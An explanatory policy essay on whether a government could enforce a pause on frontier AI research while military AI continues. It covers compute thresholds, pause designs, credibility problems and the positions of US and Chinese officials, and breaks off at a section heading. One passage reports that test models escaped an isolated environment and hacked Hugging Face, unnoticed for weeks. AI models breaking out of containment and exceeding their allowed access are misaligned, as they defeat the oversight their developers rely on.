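# Whether a government could credibly enforce a pause on AI research while military AI development continues

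## What a selective pause is and what would make it credible

A selective pause is a halt on advanced AI research that leaves a government's own military AI work running. Most proposals to pause AI tend to be selective, though they don't use the term, because they address companies while armed forces and intelligence agencies go on buying and building the technology. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on extreme risks, called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In its letter, which Defense Daily quoted, the institute asked for a pause that would be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, answered "No", as Demarest reported in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023).

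The same split appeared again on 23 September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to pause advanced AI development and Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Stanley said up to two million people a week used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. Before it opened, perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department used AI.

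If Congress passed a pause and Stanley's office kept developing military AI, the government would be telling companies that the research is too dangerous to continue while continuing some of it itself. It is not obvious that the government could enforce such a rule at home, or that its public and rival states would have any reason to believe in it.

### Frontier models and training compute

Pause proposals usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Most capable" is too vague for a law, so the usual substitute is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. California's AI transparency law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the California Department of Technology must review that definition every year. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for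 xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's figure, and put runs above 10²² under international monitoring. The gap between the treaty's ban and California's figure equals a little under three years of growth in training compute at Epoch AI's rate. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use compute as a proxy.

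Training compute is a proxy for capability, but the relationship between them changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. On that trend, a model that takes 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train today could be matched within a 10²⁴ FLOP limit in two years. This is why their draft restricts research into training methods as well as training itself.

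The word "superintelligence" is also ambiguous. Sanders and Casar's bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies it to systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. President Trump now prefers the word for AI in general because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The federal government has adopted this usage, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), so a US official who praises super intelligence may mean an ordinary chatbot.

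General-purpose models are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military ends. Training on very broad data produces a system that can write, program, summarise and plan, and the user picks the task. Within the military, a single training run can support both administration and operations. A person familiar with military uses at OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists of routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting. But the Pentagon also runs commercial frontier models on its classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that troops use versions of ChatGPT and Grok on Maven, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform.

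### Three kinds of military AI

"Military AI" covers work that a pause would touch very differently.

Narrow weapon functions are the oldest kind of military AI. A computer-vision model that only identifies vehicles in drone footage, for example, usually takes far less compute to train than a frontier model. But a narrow function doesn't imply that the model was originally built for the military. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that modern AI-powered weapons may rely on models that developers first made for civilian purposes.

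General models used for planning and intelligence are a newer and faster-growing kind of military AI. The Belfer Center (2025) lists war-gaming, generating possible strategies, maintenance forecasts and logistics among their uses. The ministry is a customer for these models. In iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, describes finding commercial models already embedded in the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. He says the contracts barred using the models to plan an operation that might lead to explosions. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

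The remaining kind consists of frontier models that the state trains itself or pays a company to train. The closest known American step is a plan, described in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, to put a copy of a company's model in an accredited data centre and train it further on material such as surveillance reports. This would retrain an existing model rather than build a new one from scratch, and whether a pause would cover it depends on how the rules are written. California's definition counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original run, so a retrained copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate their treaty. A modest military retraining run would stay under that limit, but above 10²² FLOP the Pentagon would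 have to give an international technical body supervised access to the training data and wait for written approval from both an American and a Chinese on-site inspector. The Pentagon seems unlikely to accept those conditions for surveillance reports.

### Three designs for a pause

A companies-only pause, the full form of a selective pause, binds private developers but no state programmes. State programmes may be free because of a military exemption, a clause that excludes defence or national security from the rules, or because the law does not mention the state.

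A threshold pause stops everyone, including the state, from training models above a set size or capability. Armed forces may still use existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a similar halt, in which developers must stop frontier research but can keep serving their current models to customers. Such a pause is only partly selective, since much military AI is far below the threshold.

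A comprehensive pause binds armed forces and intelligence agencies as fully as companies, normally by treaty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is an example. It centres on compute thresholds, but its accompanying research bans, chip registers and inspections would also apply to the state's own sites. The bottom row of the table follows that draft, though a stricter treaty could stop more.

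| Design | Narrow weapon functions | General models for planning and intelligence | Frontier models the state trains or pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies-only pause | Continue | Existing models stay in use; companies supply no better ones | Continue |
| Threshold pause | Continue | Existing models stay in use | Stop above the line |
| Comprehensive pause | Small models continue; larger training runs need approval | Existing models stay in use, with large chip clusters under inspection | Stop, along with the research behind them |

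None of the designs does much about target recognition, so anyone worried mainly about autonomous weapons would want a different agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes nearly the reverse of a selective pause, in which compute limits apply only to military systems and civilian AI is left free.

The middle column of the top row matters because a companies-only pause would also affect the military. A ministry that rents its models from companies would stop getting newer ones. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that relying on one supplier had been a mistake, because that supplier's model might not have "kept up with the frontier". If the whole industry paused, the obvious remedy for a ministry with that worry would be to pay for frontier training itself. A companies-only pause could therefore push work from the middle column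 into the right-hand one, where the regulator could not see it. How far this would go depends on whether a company training a model under a defence contract counts as a private developer or as part of a state programme, which a carelessly drafted law could leave unclear.

### Who has to believe it

A promise is credible when others would notice a breach and the breach would hurt the promiser. A government that declares a pause makes a promise to three audiences, and they look for different things.

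Firms told to stop want to know that their competitors have stopped too. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht argues that government would have to write any industry consensus into law, since a single major defector would leave almost as much risk as before. A state with courts and inspectors can do a lot to reassure firms, but its assurances are weakest when competitors have defence contracts. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in early 2026 over limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, OpenAI signed its own deal within hours. A firm under a pause could reasonably fear that a rival with such a deal would keep its researchers and chips busy and come out ahead.

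How much a military exemption matters to the public depends largely on what the pause is for. It matters little to people who mainly fear losing their jobs, but for those who fear that developers will lose control of a system, it exempts work that could lead to that outcome. Senator Richard Blumenthal made this point about the Pentagon, saying that a runaway AI threatens it as much as any other organisation, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian newspaper report.

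Rival states care most about military AI, which a selective pause leaves out. China's reaction to the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 gives some idea of how hard they would be to persuade. A Foreign Ministry spokesman responded with talk of "fearmongering", as quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst, said of American companies that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running", in a Global Times interview carried by Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Global Times and Sputnik are state media, so this is better evidence of Beijing's public line than of what its planners think. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, expects that the line could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Ma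 was talking only about companies, and a pause that openly exempted the Pentagon would be harder for China to accept.

So a pause can be credible to one audience and not to another. Heavy fines and resident auditors might convince every AI company in California without convincing the Chinese government. Two governments might reassure each other by inspecting each other's secret sites, but their voters, who cannot see the findings, would have to take the governments' word.

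### Checking, punishing and binding oneself

Verification gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules, while enforcement is any action to prevent, stop or punish a breach. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats the two separately. Its inspections and chip counts are meant to expose hidden violations, but they do nothing to stop a state that breaks the rules openly. For that, the draft relies on diplomacy and sanctions, and then on unspecified further steps to disrupt the work. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet-policy scholars, argues that a pause would fail at enforcement because, even with perfect detection, complying governments would have no way to make a large and powerful one follow the rules again.

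If another country breaks a pause agreement, a state can respond without coercion by resuming its own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such an agreement between two countries and finds that cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a breakout (a fast or secret advance past the limit) costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. This result depends on the threatened response being believable. Enforcement at home is a different problem, because a government has plenty of power over companies but is both offender and enforcer when its own army breaks the rule.

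This leads to the commitment problem, whose classic treatment is Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling, an economist, observed that even a sincere promise may fail if everyone can see that breaking it will later be the better choice, so it helps to be able to bind oneself. Suppose a government pledges in January to keep its own laboratories under the limit, but retains the power to waive the limit for national security. If a rival shows off a better model in June, the government will be tempted to use the waiver. Because anyone could foresee that temptation when the pledge was made, few would have reason to trust it.

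A government could make the pause more credible by giving up its power to waive it or by sharing that power with another party. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions to their proposed training ban, for medical technology and self-driving vehicles for instance, but the United States and China could each veto any of them. Neither country could therefore exempt itself quietly, though either could still withdraw openly.

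A government can face the security dilemma even when nobody doubts its word. In the standard analysis, "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis argues that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, one state might train a model to find flaws in its own military networks, purely for defence. Its rival sees that the same model could find flaws in the rival's networks and trains one too. Both states are then more exposed than they were.

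Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state that only wants protection can then arm without alarming others. General-purpose models are very hard to classify this way. An exemption for missile-defence sensors might not trouble a rival much, but an exemption for frontier training leaves the rival to guess what the model will do, and prudent planners err toward assuming a greater threat. In this respect, a threshold pause should alarm rivals less than a companies-only pause, provided they can verify that the state is staying under the threshold.

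The debate has settled into three positions. The Trump administration wants no pause while China builds military AI. A second camp would start with companies. The Sanders-Casar bill would do this by statute, while Amodei's essay, as summarised in AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, proposes limits that leading developers agree with the help of democratic governments. A third camp, which includes Scher and colleagues, holds that a pause has to bind armed forces as well. The camps disagree about how dangerous the technology is, but also about questions that evidence can inform: whether law can constrain a government's own programmes, whether anyone can separate military AI from the research under pause, whether inspectors could get justified confidence about secret sites, and whether a state that caught a rival cheating would still have time to respond. They also draw different lessons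 from earlier attempts to restrain dangerous research and weapons.

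## The case against any pause while rivals build military AI

Opponents of any pause argue that AI will decide which country is militarily stronger. They expect China to keep building it whatever the United States does, so they think halting American companies would give China the lead. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who manages the administration's relations with China on AI, told a Washington audience on 8 September 2026 that "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He added that if China pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter", including the defence budget, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

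### The administration's position

President Trump shares Bessent's view of the race and also denies that AI is dangerous enough to need a pause. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (WYSO, 2026) reports that within two days of Amodei's 12 September essay, Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He also called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president (Pantazi, *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force" modeled on Space Force*, 2026).

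According to Roll Call, Trump used his speech at the UN General Assembly on 22 September to reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In the longer excerpt in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he promised to encourage the technology and leave any restraining of it to the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies.

By November, Scott Bessent had softened a little. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulation did not leave the US in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). China has in fact had binding rules on public generative-AI services since 2023, but they mostly concern content and security reviews, whereas a pause would limit the pace of research.

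The "AI Force" that Trump announced on 19 September sounded like a new military programme because he compared it to the Space Force, an armed service that Congress created in his first term. He gave no structure, budget, leader or start date, according to The Indian Express' *Trump wants an ‘AI force’. What does that actually mean?* (2026). On 4 October it became the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of senior officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

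The Super Intelligence Force's job is to coordinate the government so that America "continues to lead the World". *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), in the newsletter The White Rabbit Report, cites Politico as reporting that the charter gives the Force 120 days to report on matters including model standards and overregulation. Its powers are less clear. Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew whether Clayton's role would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to work with it. Nothing announced so far gives the Force troops, laboratories or a research budget, so it should not be counted as another military AI programme that a selective pause would leave running. But it gives the Pentagon's research chief a say in whether companies face limits.

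### The 2023 Senate hearing

American officials were making this argument well before Trump's second term. In April 2023 a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity took evidence on military AI, soon after the Future of Life Institute published its letter. Senator Mike Rounds, its senior Republican, said AI would be "the determining factor in all future great power competition" and that the greater risk was "taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead". Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity firm Shift5, added that a country that stopped developing would also lose its influence over ethical standards, according to TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S.*

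Jason Matheny, then president of the research organisation RAND, made the narrower objection that it was "unclear how we would use that pause". Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, shared his concerns. But Matheny also wanted strong export controls on advanced chips, and he wanted companies to report large computing clusters and models above a set size. A government would need much the same information to enforce a pause. Matheny objected to pausing without a plan, so a better plan might answer his objection.

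The witnesses testified roughly five weeks after GPT-4's release. Their testimony is good evidence of how old the argument is, but it is not a reliable guide to what Rounds, Matheny or Sankar would say about pausing the far stronger systems of 2026.

### The argument in Beijing

Bessent does not explain how an AI lead would cancel out a defence budget. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, gives a fuller account in an essay that a state magazine published on 13 September. In the translation in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI the main arena of technological competition and a new arena for rivalry among major powers. He writes that whoever uses algorithms to perceive more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and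 Iran, where he says AI merged intelligence, identified targets and supported decisions. The passage appears in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

Chen does take AI's dangers seriously, though mostly foreign ones such as cyberattacks, espionage and propaganda. He wants tighter party control and more government supervision, but also more research into chips, software frameworks and basic theory. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that he did not mention the American calls for a slowdown, so his essay shows how his ministry thinks about AI in general and is not a reply to Amodei.

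Chen also complains that countries with an AI advantage invoke "national security" to deny others advanced technology. That helps explain why a slowdown proposed by an American company would meet suspicion. Amodei had asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China so that the United States would stay ahead, and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could mean while the United States was restricting China's access to computing power.

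China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said all parties should promote "open and inclusive development", as quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, was more combative. He said China was pushing to lead because it would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance".

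American opponents of a pause mainly fear one that binds only their own side, but China has a reason to resist even a pause that both sides keep, because freezing both countries at their present level would preserve any American lead. This supports the claim that "China won't pause" better than anything Bessent said. Still, none of these statements was a response to an actual offer, such as a joint halt in exchange for looser chip controls, and governments often publicly reject proposals that they later negotiate.

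### The premises

The American argument can be set out in six premises.

1. *Fact:* superiority in AI will decide which major power could defeat the other.
2. *Fact:* China would keep developing advanced AI if the United States stopped.
3. *Fact:* the United States could not check whether China was keeping a promise to stop.
4. *Fact:* the American lead is too small to survive a pause.
5. *Fact:* halting American companies would also hold back the American military.
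6. *Value:* the added risk of defeat by China matters more than the added risk of losing control of AI.

If all six claims are true, the United States should not pause. The fifth is probably the easiest to defend, because the Pentagon relies on commercial models. It also makes a pause that covers only companies look like a bad choice to opponents, because that pause would weaken the armed forces without reassuring China.

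The first premise is a forecast, and the fighting in Iran is weak support for it. That war may show that AI helps a much stronger military find targets, but not that AI would decide a war between equals. Lospinoso told the 2023 hearing that "most major weapons systems are not AI-ready" because the Pentagon struggled to extract data from them. A country could therefore have the best models and still be slow to turn them into military strength.

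Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations at Deakin University, defends the third premise in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Inspectors can examine a centrifuge plant, he argues, but the data, algorithms, computing power and talent behind AI are spread across the world economy, so each side would have to slow down without knowing whether the other had. He prefers rules that each side benefits from following whatever the other does, such as human authorisation for lethal force and crisis hotlines. The two governments have moved some way in that direction, without agreeing to slow down. On 10 November Bessent described a dialogue in which they would share methods for testing models and warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and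 competition* (2026).

On the fourth premise, Trump's boast to the UN that the United States leads "by a lot" weakens his own conclusion, because a country that far ahead may have time to pause. The argument needs a narrow lead, and there is some evidence for one. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times describes Chinese open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) as nearly as powerful as American ones. RedState's figures of 376 Chinese AI data centres and at least 4,767 American ones don't settle how large the lead is, because a single large site can hold more chips than dozens of small ones. How long the United States would stay ahead if it paused is a separate question, and harder to estimate.

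Another of Bessent's statements weakens the fourth premise. Chinese models "distill from the US models", he told a House committee on 15 September, "which is a polite scientific word for steal" (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). Distilling means training one model on the outputs of another. If Chinese developers depend on this as heavily as he suggests, an American halt would slow them too, because they would have no newer American models to copy. It would not stop them, since they have their own researchers and could keep learning from the existing models.

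### Whether the winner would be safe

The main reply to this camp is that racing endangers the winner too, since it hardly matters which country built a system if its developers lose control of it. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, but he thinks the United States can protect its lead with chip controls and use some of it to proceed more cautiously.

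Suppose, for illustration, that an American pause would raise the probability of Chinese military dominance by 20 percentage points and lower the probability of losing control of AI by 5. Continuing would then be the better choice only if losing control were less than four times as bad as Chinese dominance. People who equate losing control with extinction would probably choose to pause, while those who think it would be a serious but recoverable accident would not.

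Trump avoids this weighing by treating the 5 as zero. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have contradicted that factual claim by calling for slower development, which one would not expect from people selling the product. Bessent gives a reason to discount their warnings. He told the House committee that the large laboratories must not achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules that they shape to their own advantage. Incumbents sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, but that motive explains support for expensive licences better than it explains support for a slowdown that would bind the incumbents themselves.

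A better answer accepts the danger but denies that an American pause would reduce it much. If China carries on, someone still builds the dangerous system, perhaps a year or two later and perhaps with less care. Bessent's remark that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys have this" suggests this argument. In the example, a pause might then cut the risk of losing control by only 1 point instead of 5, while still raising the chance of Chinese dominance by 20 points. Losing control would have to be twenty times as bad as Chinese dominance to justify stopping.

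This is the camp's strongest argument against an American pause that China does not join. It is much weaker against a joint pause, because both countries would stop and the reduction in risk would be larger. According to Casar, some critics in the technology industry object only to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Anyone who also rejects a joint pause has to rely on the third premise, that nobody could check whether both countries had stopped.

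The camp also doubts that the United States should use up its lead on a pause. Nobody knows the lead's exact size, and Matheny's question about what a pause would be for applies however much time the lead allows. Bessent also sees the lead as a source of bargaining power. In May he said that China would not be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He may be right, but bargaining power is useful only to a government willing to offer something in return. The dialogue he described in November puts no limit on American development, so China has little reason to accept limits alone.

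## The case for pausing companies first

A government can restrain its own companies without China's consent. It has courts and inspectors, and only a few firms to watch. Supporters of pausing companies first want it to use those powers now and negotiate about armed forces later. The two main proposals of this kind are the Sanders-Casar bill and Amodei's plan for a slowdown, though only the bill would make companies stop.

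### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department is running and has written safety rules. Any company building advanced AI would need a federal charter, and regulators could inspect its models and premises and question its employees, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Companies would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call.

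People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. They might also have to surrender their technology to the federal government for destruction.

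The sponsors narrowed their description of the banned systems in September. On 3 September, their summary covered AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, their release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered AI that exceeds people across most domains. The change matters because the best models of 2026 arguably already meet the earlier test, and Casar has promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT".

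The sponsors want to start with companies partly because the known failures happened at companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,000 agents took part, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted to incidents. No military laboratory has reported anything similar, but they don't usually publish their accidents.

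Casar answered critics who want an international agreement first by saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good reply to people who would leave safety to the companies, but it doesn't address the worry that China would carry on. The bill responds to that worry by directing the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders has also urged Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping, as Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. The sponsors want a treaty but would not delay the domestic pause until there is one.

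The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), and Casar was promoting the bill again by the end of that month. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the new members take their seats in January. Trump can still veto it and has promised to become "Mr. Veto". Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

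Trump did add that "at some point we'll probably make deals". A deal on AI would more likely start from a narrower bill with sponsors in both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Unless Trump changes his mind, a mandatory pause probably has to wait for another president.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

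Amodei came to this position recently. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, he still thought in January 2026 that slowing AI was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because of the Hugging Face incident.

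Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This step needs government help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), Amodei suggested that Washington could issue waivers. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

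Amodei says that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises a passage in which he argues that democracies acting alone can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down for longer, he fears, those projects could pull ahead and dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

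Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants talks with China while "holding the line on export controls", and backs three bills to tighten those controls. He also proposes legislation that would let regulators block the training of models that lack adequate safeguards. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

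Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

The heads of the other leading companies supported the September plan to different degrees. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes them. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though details still had to be settled, and connected it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Only Altman made a specific commitment, and none of the three endorsed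 a halt.

These promises are weak evidence that companies would restrain themselves. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Charlie Bullock of LawAI observes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override some state AI laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Even the evaluators have not had full employee-like access so far, partly because the companies need to protect their intellectual property (thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

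This strengthens the case for a law, which would bind every company on the same day. The government has also shown it can act quickly. In June 2026 it caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). But it is easier to check that a public product is off than that a training run inside a data centre has stopped, so a pause would need inspectors with the kind of access that Amodei describes.

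### What restraint at home would achieve

Supporters expect a pause on companies to slow military AI as well. Companies employ most of the researchers who can build a frontier model and own most of the chips, so if they stopped, nobody would be supplying the Pentagon with better models. Opponents of a pause consider this dependence a drawback, but it appeals to people who fear losing control of AI in anybody's hands, because a law aimed at a handful of firms could also restrain the military.

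Supporters also argue that the military would lose little of what it has. A drone that recognises vehicles, or a planning tool built on last year's model, works just as well after a pause as before it. Bauschard's criticism of Amodei supports this argument. He argues that a higher benchmark score alone does not produce a drone fleet, which also takes minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains. A country could keep improving all of those while frontier AI research was paused. The argument is weaker for cyber operations, where a better model may directly find flaws that an older one missed.

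The third benefit is diplomatic. Halting its companies would let the United States show restraint without giving up any weapons, and other countries could see much of the result, since new models would stop appearing. The halt would do little military harm but would cost American companies a lot of money, which should make it more convincing than a speech. China might still read it as a tactic. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington will need the threat of throttling to get a mutual one. An American halt might start a negotiation, but China is unlikely to copy it out of goodwill.

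### How long the American lead would last

The companies-first case depends heavily on how quickly China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers the most useful estimates. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times the computing power of the leading Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The article cites an estimate that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by distilling American models, which they could do less of if American companies slowed down.

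Capability also rises much more slowly than compute. If a sixteenfold advantage, or four doublings, gives the United States a 13-month lead, each halving of American compute would shorten that lead by a little over three months. On these figures, the United States could take half the computing power away from its frontier companies and still be ahead.

ChinaTalk's article is about slowdowns, but its numbers also roughly suggest what would follow a complete halt. Chinese developers could keep learning from the American models already released, so they might catch up after about seven months. To pull ahead, they would have to rely on their own computing power, and that would take until about 13 months after the halt. This assumes that Chinese computing power keeps growing at its usual rate and that the United States does not loosen its chip controls. If American companies have stronger models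 that they haven't released, China would need a couple of months more.

A pause of less than a year therefore looks like an acceptable risk, even for someone who shares Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead. But the Sanders-Casar pause has no fixed end. It would last until Congress created a department and the department hired staff and wrote rules for a technology that few people in government understand. That could easily take more than 13 months. The sponsors could reduce the danger by setting up the department before the pause began, or by requiring a vote in Congress to renew the pause after a year.

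### Who inherits the researchers and chips

The most serious objection to pausing companies first is that the government could continue their work itself. Within a month of Congress passing a companies-only pause, thousands of frontier researchers could have no frontier work to do, and the largest data centres could have spare capacity. The Pentagon would already have contracts with many of the firms involved, and could hire the researchers and rent the chips. Even the bill's penalties would add to this risk, since a company that surrendered a forbidden model for destruction would be handing it to the federal government.

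In that case the pause would do little to reduce the danger, and it would move the work from companies that publicly report some of their accidents to classified sites that report none. It would also fail as a diplomatic signal, because Chinese planners would see American frontier research disappear from public view just as the Pentagon's computing budget rose, and they would probably assume the worst.

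Supporters can answer by turning the companies-only pause into a threshold pause. The law would forbid any training run above the threshold, whoever paid for it. The Pentagon could still hire the researchers, but only to work with existing models or train small ones. Some rules already proposed would suit this design because they apply to models rather than to their owners. For example, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies should automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Congress could apply the same rule to a defence laboratory. The Sanders-Casar bill says that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, though whether that phrase covers a federal agency is a separate legal question.

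A threshold pause would be harder to pass politically. The Pentagon might accept a companies-only pause because it leaves the Pentagon's own programmes alone, but a threshold pause would cover them. Someone would also have to check compliance at classified sites, which evaluators with ordinary company credentials could not freely enter. Even so, Congress could pass a threshold pause without waiting for a treaty.

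## The case for a pause that also binds armed forces

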